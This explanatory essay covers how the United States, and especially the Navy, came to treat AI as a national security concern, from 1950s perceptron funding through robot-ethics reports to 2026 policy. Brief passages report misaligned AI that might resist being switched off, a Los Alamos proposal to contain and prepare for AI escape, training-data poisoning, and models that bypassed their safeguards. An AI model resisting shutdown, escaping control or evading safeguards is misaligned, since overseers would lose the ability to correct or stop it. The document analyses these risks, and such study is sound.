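# Artificial intelligence as a national security concern: the US Navy's consultations and the race between states

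## What does it mean to call AI a matter of national security?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as recognising an object, translating a text or planning a route. Armed forces have paid for AI research since the 1950s, but governments now believe far more depends on it. Politicians in Washington say AI could settle the balance of power between the United States and China, and some also call it a danger to both countries. The US Navy is a useful case because its record runs from funding one of the first learning machines to its 2026 strategy.

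A politician who calls something a matter of national security usually wants the label to justify something, such as more money, more secrecy or an exemption from a rule. Political scientists call this securitisation.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the "Copenhagen School" of international relations, set out securitisation theory in a 1998 book. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the process begins when someone with authority, usually a minister or another member of an elite, declares that an urgent threat endangers the survival of something valued (the "referent object"), often the state. This declaration is only a "securitising move" until an audience accepts it. If the audience does, the speaker can take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow.

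How readily people accept something as a security threat does not match how dangerous it is. Traffic kills more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments treat road deaths as a matter of ordinary policy, while they responded to terrorism after 2001 with mass surveillance and war. A securitised threat may still be real, but the theory explains only how it gained its political status, so judging the danger requires other evidence.

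A congressional hearing in June 2025 shows most of what is involved in calling AI a matter of national security. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chairman John Moolenaar told his colleagues, "We are in a new Cold War". He wanted to protect a future led by "free nations", and he asked for support for his Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips and oblige American companies to alert the government when they detect diversion. Representative Zach Nunn went further and called the contest "the Manhattan Project of our generation", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Both men used the language of emergency, but Moolenaar's proposal was an ordinary bill that Congress could amend or ignore.

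Other measures come closer to what the theory describes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a commission advising Congress on China recommended in 2024 that it fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks). President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had an annex that stayed classified, partly because it dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds export controls on semiconductors, restrictions on Chinese investment and visa limits for Chinese AI researchers, and treats all of these as successful securitisation.

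Emergency powers normally free the state from its own constraints, but waiving rules for AI often benefits companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies have reason to encourage policymakers to think this way. Amazon, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that open markets and technological dynamism best served the country's security as well as its economy.

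A security framing need not lead to emergency powers, though. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five statements by US government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found two ways of talking. Some speakers named an adversary, pressed for haste and justified exceptional measures, while others described diffuse future harms and asked for monitoring and rules. They illustrated the difference with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, and Biden's 2023 executive order. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%. The gap probably reflects the writers' jobs as much as their beliefs, since a security commission will write about armed forces whatever it thinks of AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells largely accept this. Their method covers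 only speakers, so it cannot show whether any audience was persuaded.

The two researchers prefer the language of risk because they think it makes lasting cooperation easier. They point out that reporting duties like those Biden's order placed on developers are routine in aviation and pharmaceuticals. By contrast, some critics of the Copenhagen School have argued in the case of climate change that a dire enough problem should be securitised so that governments mobilise in time. The same disagreement exists in AI policy, and it is hard to settle without first asking which danger people have in mind.

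### Four claims under one phrase

People use the vocabulary of AI security so loosely that *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, lists "taxonomy and language clarification" as a priority. Usage also differs between governments. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appear unusually often near "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The strongest association was with "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" in the American ones, and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. These associations are weak evidence for their larger conclusion that the three governments are regulating entirely different things, but they do show that governments using the same words may not have the same aims.

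In American debate, "AI is a national security issue" can make at least four claims.

In the simplest sense, AI is a matter of national security because it is military equipment, and armed forces that use it well may fight better than those that do not. In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. He thought AGI could change the balance in old contests, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search. People who see AI this way will want to change procurement, for example by requiring fewer approvals before a unit can get a working tool.

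AI can also matter to security because it supports the economic and technological base of a state's power. The typical remedy is to deny a rival access to the technology. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified at the June 2025 hearing, cited an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. Mahmood (2026), a later witness before the same committee, cited warnings from Google and Anthropic about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Measures of this kind, such as checking the location of chips to address smuggling, do not give sailors better tools.

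A separate worry is that small groups could use AI to cause serious harm. Mitre described AGI as a possible "malicious mentor" that could take a non-expert through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. One policy suited to this threat is to require companies that synthesise DNA to screen every customer's order. Generous, Cook and Pruet judged in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a November 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. They warned that this might be true only of the technology at the time. They also admitted that they had no satisfactory answer, since safeguards on models break easily, freely downloadable models are only slightly behind the best ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

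The AI system itself could also be a threat. Mitre called a system misaligned when it operates in ways inconsistent with what its developers or users intend. In the extreme case, it might resist being switched off. Deterrence works on opponents who notice threats, weigh consequences and change course, and Generous and colleagues doubted that an uncontrolled AI would do any of this. They proposed studying such behaviour on a machine cut off from all networks, and preparing teams for an escape. Chip controls aimed at Beijing do not protect against a misaligned system built by an American company.

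Many people hold all four views, and sometimes one policy serves several of them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that if the government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the same safeguards would keep those models from terrorists. At other times the views conflict, and calling AI a security matter doesn't settle which should take priority. Shorter approvals get a tool to the troops sooner but leave less time to find out how it can go wrong. Publishing a model for anyone to download may spread American technology abroad, but it also puts the model within reach of the small groups in Mitre's third problem.

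### Beall's two races

Talk of an "AI race" has the same problem, which definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence help clarify. Mitre defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat at the June hearing, added the condition that the system can act without human intervention, so people who use the term may disagree about whether a given system qualifies. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described superintelligence as AI "far smarter and more capable than humans" and reported that leading companies plan to pursue it once they reach AGI.

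Beall helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now leads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first is "for commercial dominance", by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. It includes the race to field AI in armed forces, and Beall regarded all of it as familiar great-power politics with new tools. The second is the race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time because the people who build such a system might lose control of it.

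Beall wanted tighter protection of American technology and faster adoption, along with "deregulation and acceleration", for the commercial and military race. For superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. He had been blunter a few weeks earlier in a talk to AI specialists, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), where he said that "conflating these races invites catastrophe", that the AGI race with China could only be survived, and that Washington should prepare options as drastic as nationalising AI development.

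Beall's two races overlap. The same companies, chips and models serve both, so speeding up one probably speeds up the other. Beall also told the committee that a hostile state with superintelligence could cause a crisis. That gives each government a reason to want it first, so his second race is also between nations. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, divides the field differently, into one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either.

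Despite these objections, the stakes still differ. A navy that fields AI second loses an edge, perhaps a serious one, but can try to recover it. If Beall is right about superintelligence, even the country that finishes first could be among the losers. Some members of Congress share this concern. At the same hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Representative Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked a later panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" in the race, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reported.

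### Why frontier models fit older categories badly

Both races now depend largely on frontier models. Biden's 2024 memorandum defined a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts such models with the previous generation, most of which developers built for a single application. A single model can now draft a report, write software and look for weaknesses in someone else's software. Because the definition is relative, a model can drop out of the category as better systems appear, even if it is as dangerous as before.

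In the memorandum, the White House (2024) compared AI with radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, which the state developed or commissioned for purposes it had chosen. Private companies, however, build frontier models mainly for commercial customers. The same product goes to hospitals, students and armed forces, so a government cannot easily restrict it as it would a weapon. AI is also harder to monitor physically than nuclear weapons, which, as Beall observed in his talk, require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. Advanced AI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have.

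The state may also struggle to use what the companies make. Generous and colleagues reported in 2025 that American defence agencies had little ability to apply the most powerful models to many important needs because they lacked computing infrastructure and flexible procurement. Long timescales are part of the problem. The Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, was due for completion in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Planners have to guess now what a rival's AI might make possible over those decades.

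### Military money before today's systems

The Navy's interest in AI goes back to the 1950s, when the Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. His perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and gave one of two answers depending on whether the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, it adjusted the weights. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a version running on an IBM 704 computer. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Today's neural networks, including frontier models, still learn by adjusting weights, but they use more complex methods and are much larger.

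In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a much bigger programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Japan's trade ministry had begun its "Fifth Generation" project the year before, aiming to build computers that could reason, and American officials feared losing their lead in computing. Japan was an ally, so they were worried about technological power much more than attack. DARPA nevertheless designed its programme around military uses: a vehicle that could drive itself for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around its aircraft carriers. Congress paid for the programme through the ordinary defence budget. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the cost at about $1 billion over the decade to 1993, by which time DARPA had turned from machine intelligence to high-performance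 computing.

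## What has the US Navy asked outside experts about AI, and what was it told?

The Navy spent its early AI money on machines, but from 2007 the Office of Naval Research also paid outside experts to consider what armed machines might do wrong. The Navy later commissioned a safety plan. Public documents describe the advice in detail but include much less about what the Navy did with it.

### Robots for the battlefield

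*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), written for the Office of Naval Research, was one of the first dedicated studies of the risks and ethics of robots that fight. Patrick Lin directed a group on the ethics of new technology at California Polytechnic State University, and George Bekey had founded a robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. Three other scholars served as consultants, according to the press release *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, 2009). Lin, Bekey and Abney described their work as a preliminary investigation, meant to guide research on military robots without delaying it. They were surprised that the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

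They called a machine autonomous if, once switched on, it could operate for long periods in the real world without outside control, at least in some of its functions. Few weapons in 2008 came close to meeting this definition. SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, could drive itself towards a target, but a soldier at a safe distance fired the gun. The Navy's Phalanx gun was the main American exception, since it could shoot down incoming missiles without human approval.

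Lin and colleagues listed seven "market forces" driving the development of military robots and creating a need for ethics to guide it. The most obvious was the robots' usefulness. According to news reports, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Congress had also set deadlines for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared that these deadlines would push the armed forces into fielding badly designed machines.

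The experts also saw the conduct of human soldiers as a reason to build robots. In an Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a civilian when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot doesn't act out of fear or revenge, so the experts thought it might commit fewer war crimes. Its cameras might also discourage people nearby from committing them.

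Other forces on the list were reasons for caution. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned and killed nine South African soldiers. Civilian computer systems had caused power cuts that spread too fast for anyone to step in, and decades of films had led the public to expect the worst of robots. The remaining force was the software's growing complexity.

### Why programmers cannot foresee everything

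Lin and colleagues called it badly outdated to assume, as many people do, that a robot will do only what someone has programmed it to do. Teams write programs with millions of lines of code, and no member of the team knows the whole program, so nobody can be certain what a command will do when parts of the code interact in untested ways. Complexity alone can also produce "emergent" behaviour that nobody programmed. Some robots also learn from experience, and Lin and colleagues reasoned that if engineers could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it in directly.

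The paper's argument about learning is too hasty. Engineers often use learning because they can't write down how to do a task, even though they can predict roughly how well the finished system will do it. For example, nobody can write rules for reading every person's handwriting, but testing a trained system on fresh samples will show how often it misreads them. Such a prediction holds only while new cases resemble the samples, and here the paper's argument is stronger. It predicted that military robots would work in places far less orderly than a factory, where conditions might differ a great deal from those in any test.

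### Rules, learning and obedience

A robot must be able to choose some actions itself if nobody can script them all in advance. Lin and colleagues compared several ways to give it that ability.

A "top-down" design starts with an ethical theory and turns it into software. The theory might be a set of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. A criminal could get around that law by having one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it, since none of them would detect that it was harming anyone. An armed robot would also break the law whenever it was used to harm people. Utilitarianism, under which an agent should choose whatever action has the best overall results, avoids rigid rules but requires more calculation than a robot could finish in time. It might also justify killing an innocent person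 to prevent a riot.

In a "bottom-up" design, the robot learns by trial and error, with feedback, much as a child does. The authors thought this worked best for a machine with one clear goal, but a robot in battle has several and often lacks the information to choose between them. A neural network also gives no explanation of its choices.

They preferred a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, which they linked to virtue ethics, which judges a person's character before any single act. Engineers would give the robot some rules, then train it until it reliably behaved as a good soldier would in the same role. They admitted that this was far beyond the technology of 2008. Until it became possible, they suggested programming robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Those rules are already written down, but many are vague. An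 officer who must minimise civilian harm can use judgement, but a robot may need an exact limit on how many civilian deaths are acceptable to kill one enemy leader.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that armed forces could never justly use autonomous weapons, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that one committed. Lin and colleagues replied that the robot should have what they called a "slave morality". It could learn better ways to reach its goals but could never change the goals, which would include obeying the laws of war. It would therefore remain a tool, and the commander who chose to use it would be responsible unless a programmer or manufacturer was at fault.

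This answer is hard to reconcile with their earlier comments about unpredictable software. Even if the rule against attacking civilians never changes, a robot that learns may change how it decides who is a civilian. Its commander could then have to answer for a killing that he neither ordered nor could have foreseen, which is close to Sparrow's objection. They conceded elsewhere that putting all the blame on the commander might be too simple, and they asked for more work on the legal chain of responsibility.

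### How safe is safe enough?

Lin and colleagues judged whether a risk was acceptable by asking whether the people exposed to it had consented, whether they knew what they were consenting to, who they were, and how serious and likely the harm would be. They found that consent mattered little, because soldiers already accept some danger from their own side's weapons and the laws of war give civilians no right to know how much danger they are in. They gave more weight to whether robots would put civilians at greater risk than human soldiers do.

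The report therefore set a comparative standard, under which an armed force could deploy an autonomous robot once extensive tests indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. It acknowledged a "first-generation problem" with this standard, which is that nobody knows what mistakes a new kind of robot will make until it makes them. As a solution, it proposed a long series of increasingly realistic trials, starting in places with no people. It later accepted that no trial could test a complex program in every situation it might meet.

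An excellent average record can also hide the kind of failure that matters most. A bad soldier is only one person, but a software fault is present in every robot that runs the software, so the whole fleet could fail at once.

They grouped the issues under six headings: legal, just-war, technical, human-robot, societal, and "other and future" challenges. Many of the issues are dilemmas. In one, a commander orders an attack on a house, and the robot's sensors detect children inside. If the robot refuses, it may save the children, but the commander can no longer count on it to obey. A switch that shuts down a runaway robot also gives the enemy a way to disable it. Robots that keep soldiers alive may make it easier for a government to start a war, although the authors pointed out that the same is true of armour and battlefield medicine.

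Their account of how the technology would spread came close to describing an arms race. They expected other states to copy American robots and thought a country that gave them up alone would only handicap itself, which made the rush to develop them "understandable and irresistible". They wrote that the United States might argue that it should develop the robots first and then use its lead to stop others, but that every nation believes it is in the right, so a lasting solution would probably need new treaties. They did not think the dangers were close enough to justify halting research.

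They advised the Navy to aim for robots that behave at least as ethically as human soldiers, to test them rigorously and to tell the public more about military plans. They considered it especially urgent to find a way for robots to tell fighters from civilians. Until then, they suggested, commanders could confine lethal robots to "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. Engineers could also build robots that target only weapons, or that have no instinct for self-defence and so can hold their fire when threatened.

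### The "warrior code" headlines

The Times of London gave a different impression of the report in a 2009 story headlined *Military's Killer Robots Must Learn Warrior Code*, which warned that without such a code "the world risks untold atrocities at their steely hands". In the report, a "warrior code of ethics" is one possible list of virtues for the hybrid design, and Lin and colleagues said that someone still had to work out what it would contain. They discussed robots running amok, but they thought hacking was a near-term danger and machines that rewrote their own morality a distant one. The atrocities that concerned them most were the ones human soldiers were already committing, which they hoped robots would reduce.

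Some outlets also got the authorship wrong. io9's *Robots Must Study To Be Warriors, Claim US Navy* attributed the report to the Office of Naval Research, which had only paid for it. Gizmodo described the content more accurately, explaining the code as programmed rules plus a period of learning, but presented the report as the military's own first step. *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, a post on the blog Rough Type, correctly credited the university group.

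The Navy's use of the advice is hard to trace. *Robots in War* (2009), a shorter version of the report, was published under the same Navy awards, and by then Lin also had a post at the US Naval Academy. In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review some kinds of autonomous weapon. The directive aims to prevent unintended attacks, which matches the report's concerns, but there is no clear public evidence that the report influenced it.

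### Moral reasoning in the laboratory

The Office of Naval Research returned to the subject in 2014, when it awarded $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale to study whether a robot could reason about right and wrong. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the team. The grant funded experiments on a question that Lin and colleagues had treated mainly as philosophy.

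In 2015, Scheutz and Gordon Briggs demonstrated a small humanoid robot that could refuse orders. Before obeying, it checked whether it knew how to do the task, whether it was able to, whether the speaker had the authority to ask, and whether the action would break a rule. When someone told it to walk off the edge of a table, it refused because that was unsafe. It agreed once the person promised to catch it. The demonstration showed that engineers can build reasoned refusal into a machine, at least in a simple tabletop test. But the robot relied on what it was told, so a false promise would also have sent it over the edge.

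Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, studied what people expect of robots. In two online experiments, he and his colleagues presented 316 participants with a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly of a robot than of a human, and they blamed the robot more for not making it. If the same is true in war, a robot that behaves exactly like a good soldier may still fall short of what the public expects.

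Meanwhile, Ray Mabus, the Secretary of the Navy, pressed for more unmanned systems in speeches and a memo in 2015. He told a naval conference that April that the F-35 should be the last piloted strike fighter the department would ever buy, and he created a senior post to coordinate unmanned systems. Mabus was giving directions, so his memo is better evidence of what the Navy wanted from the technology than of what advice it sought.

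### The 2019 safety plan

By 2019 the Navy's advisers were more concerned with the organisation that would use a robot than with the robot's morality. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019) proposed an "action plan" for the Navy. Larry Lewis worked at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a federally funded research centre in Virginia. His sponsor was N81, an office on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The plan gives CNA's opinion, not necessarily the Navy's.

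Lewis thought the Pentagon was neglecting safety in favour of ethics. He used "safety" to mean preventing civilian deaths, fratricide (attacks on one's own side) and accidents that escalate into war. The Pentagon had a board drafting ethical principles and wanted ethicists at its Joint AI Center, but CNA complained in its summary of the revised edition that the Pentagon had taken no comparable steps on safety. Lewis wanted people with technical and operational knowledge to lead the safety work, since ethicists have different expertise.

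His method came from ordinary risk management. An organisation establishes the context it works in, then identifies the risks, analyses and evaluates them, acts to reduce them, and keeps reviewing the results.

The Navy had recently become dependent on industry. Lewis compared the research spending of five large technology companies with US government spending on computing research, and found that the companies spent six times as much in 2010 and fifteen times as much in 2018. He compared the companies' whole research budgets with one category of federal spending, so the figures overstate the gap in AI, though the companies probably did spend more. The Navy would have to learn about the weaknesses of AI largely from private firms, and the Pentagon has since asked AI companies, in contracts, to forecast risks.

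The other important part was trust. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some units kept using inferior equipment because they knew it and did not understand the replacement. Too much trust can be worse. In 2003 an Army Patriot missile battery in Iraq misidentified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the operator approved without examining the other information he had. Lewis also described an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot guide behaved erratically while leading about forty people through an unfamiliar building. He said they all still followed it when an emergency seemed to break out. He concluded that the armed forces need a "Goldilocks" level of trust, based on experience of how a system performs.

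Lewis divided the risks into those that come with AI anywhere and those that arise from the way the Navy would use it. The general risks were bias, behaviour that nobody can predict or explain, and tampering. An enemy might, for example, plant errors in the data used to train a ship's computers instead of breaking into them. The Navy's own risks came from software that advises commanders and from autonomous weapons. For the weapons, Lewis drew on past accidents. In most cases of fratricide, someone in the force knew the target was friendly, but the information never reached the person who fired.

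That finding suggests that much of the danger lies outside the weapon, and most of Lewis's nine measures for safer autonomy follow from it. In his example of defending a port, the Navy could place its sensors and weapons to allow more time to react, and require a warning before any shot. It could design a weapon to disable a boate before trying to sink it, and keep a human supervisor aware of where friendly ships and civilians are. If an enemy jams communications, the weapon could return to a set location instead of deciding alone. Commanders could also let an unmanned vessel take risks they would not ask of a crew, such as moving closer to see whether a threat is real. Lin and colleagues had made a similar point about self-defence eleven years earlier.

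The plan ends with six recommendations:

- Navy leaders should convene a board to examine the uses and risks of AI and challenge common assumptions. Lewis's model was a Marine Corps board that rethought the service for the atomic age in 1956.
- The Navy should run regular experiments with human-machine teams and autonomous systems.
- It should use the results to refine its ideas about how to fight with AI.
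- It should assess each experiment rigorously, including how far people ought to trust the system.
- It should work with universities and companies on bias, unpredictability and tampering.
- It should make someone responsible for managing the risks.

Lewis anticipated the objection that all this would slow the Navy down. In response, he cited special operations forces in Afghanistan, who looked for flaws in their targeting after complaints about civilian casualties. They then harmed fewer civilians and completed more of their missions. The example shows that safety and effectiveness can improve together when one flaw damages both. It doesn't show that they usually do, and it has little bearing on a test that would simply take another year.

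The most outdated part of the plan is its account of the technology. Lewis assumed that the Navy would use only "narrow" AI, in which each system solves one problem and cannot adapt if the problem changes even slightly. This description no longer fits frontier models. He reported that experts thought general AI was still decades away, if it was possible at all, and he left its dangers for a separate discussion. No clear public record shows that the Navy convened his board or put one person in charge of AI safety because of the plan. The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 came almost seven years after the plan.

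### Conferences, and the question of AGI

The Navy has also consulted experts by inviting them to speak. The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, held a conference in 2019, and the Navy has brought officers and researchers together at its Naval AI Summits. Such meetings can spread an idea through a military service faster than a report can, but they are weak evidence of what the Navy believes, because hosting a speaker doesn't commit it to anything.

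None of this is a documented consultation on AGI. The Chief of Naval Operations' Strategic Studies Group might have held one. This panel in Newport developed ideas about future warfare until the Navy closed it in 2016. No public document appears to show that it asked outside researchers about AGI. Private or classified discussions may have taken place, but there is no basis for describing their content.

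### Danzig on superiority and security

The broadest warning came from Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001. In 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published his paper *Technology Roulette*, in which he argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security".

Danzig accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals. A stronger military deters attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he expected complex new technologies to bring accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects, and he predicted that the American military would sometimes lose control of what it had made. He did not think that keeping a human in the decision would solve this, because the human depends on the machine for information and may have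 very little time, both of which were problems for the Patriot operator.

Being ahead may even add to the danger. Rivals copy successful weapons, and some of them will spend less on safety. A computer virus or an engineered pathogen that escapes from a rival's laboratory can reach the United States however large the American lead is. Danzig therefore wanted the government to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to work with its adversaries on reporting systems, shared safeguards and joint emergency plans.

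Danzig's argument establishes that a government can't judge its safety by the size of its lead alone, but not that the United States would be safer with a smaller lead. Whether it would be depends on how the risk of accidents compares with the risk of facing a stronger enemy, and nobody has good figures for either. It also depends on whether rivals would copy American safety practices as readily as they copy American weapons.

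He returned to the subject in 2025 with a paper for RAND on AI and cybersecurity, subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*. This time he worried that the national security establishment was moving too slowly when AI was about to change how people attack and defend computer networks. The two papers are compatible. Waiting is dangerous if attackers can use AI to find the flaws already in software, but a navy that hurries to let AI repair its software will be running more code that none of its people wrote or fully understand.

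## How did the United States come to treat advanced AI as a security priority?

In January 2017 a panel of scientists advised the Pentagon not to overstate the importance of AGI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. In the years between, American officials changed their account of the danger several times, and each account justified different measures.

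### From a small field to a national contest

JASON, an independent group of scientists that has advised the US government on defence since 1960, reviewed the field in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. Its members wrote that neural networks with many layers had "jolted" AI research since 2010, and that AI would matter a great deal to military missions, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). They called AGI a narrow area whose fame was "disproportionate to its size", as ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* reported. They advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest. They were more worried that nobody could verify how a neural network would behave, and they wanted research to make such systems reliable enough for military use.

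ITPro claimed more in its headline than the scientists could know. The scientists described the research of their day fairly, but the size of a field is a poor guide to how dangerous its results would be. Within a few years, companies were pursuing AGI with the same kind of neural networks that the panel had discussed separately from AGI.

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's own AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means that officials try to minimise unintended bias, and "governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Esper also named an outside threat, saying that the United States had to adopt AI faster to prevail on future battlefields. The principles contain no figures, so they do not tell commanders how reliable a system must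 be. A few months earlier, Larry Lewis had complained that the Pentagon was putting ethics ahead of safety. The principles partly addressed his complaint, since reliability and the ability to switch a system off are matters of safety.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018, gave a far more alarming account. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chair. The commissioners opened their final report with the claim that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They believed China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. They also thought adversaries were already using AI for disinformation and cyberattacks, while the American government lacked people who understood the technology and the country relied on chips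 from Taiwan.

The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also asked Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Spending fell far short of that, but in 2022 Congress set aside about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, partly for the reasons the commissioners had given when they warned about chips.

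The commissioners had stretched the definition of a security problem to include universities, immigration rules and chip factories. Several of them worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies that sell computing to the government, so they had an interest in the spending they proposed. Their diagnosis may still have been right, but it needed support from people with less to gain from that spending.

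### Two answers in late 2024

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors", of misuse of AI, and of harm that "could occur even without malicious intent".

They declared it a national security priority to admit skilled foreign AI workers, told intelligence agencies to find weak points in the AI supply chain, and promised to help protect companies from foreign spies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, was to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before their release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the models' ability to act on their own. The Department of Energy was to handle nuclear risks.

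The 2020 principles had covered systems the Pentagon used, but Biden's officials now wanted to examine products private companies were about to sell to the public. They also made international rules an objective in their own right, and wrote that the country should judge its success partly by its "leadership in developing effective global norms".

A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, focused on the possibility that China would build AGI first. Its leading recommendation was the programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry its highest priority rating, which puts government orders at the front of a supplier's queue. They wrote little about why they believed China was racing to develop AGI, although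 their case for moving quickly depended on that belief. The original Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one in time for the war.

Congress never created the programme. In November 2025, Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is a Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, and AGI is not its declared aim.

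### Deregulation, then testing

Trump took office in January 2025 and within days told officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance", mainly with China, in both developing and fielding AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The White House saw losing this race as the threat, and regulation as part of that threat because it slowed American companies down. It therefore proposed to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". But it also wanted the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

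Less than a year later the administration was more cautious. Klare attributes the change partly to models that had bypassed their safeguards and to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its technology. Another cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that it could help hackers break into sensitive systems. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and work with industry (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). It lets the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then submit those models for government review before release, which gives them time to repair any flaws.

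A few days later Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay" and blamed earlier administrations for holding them back with bureaucracy. He warned of foreign rivals and also of suppliers, who might switch off or alter systems that troops depended on. Agencies must now prevent this, for example through their contracts, and must end most contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. He also ordered rigorous testing and made commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties.

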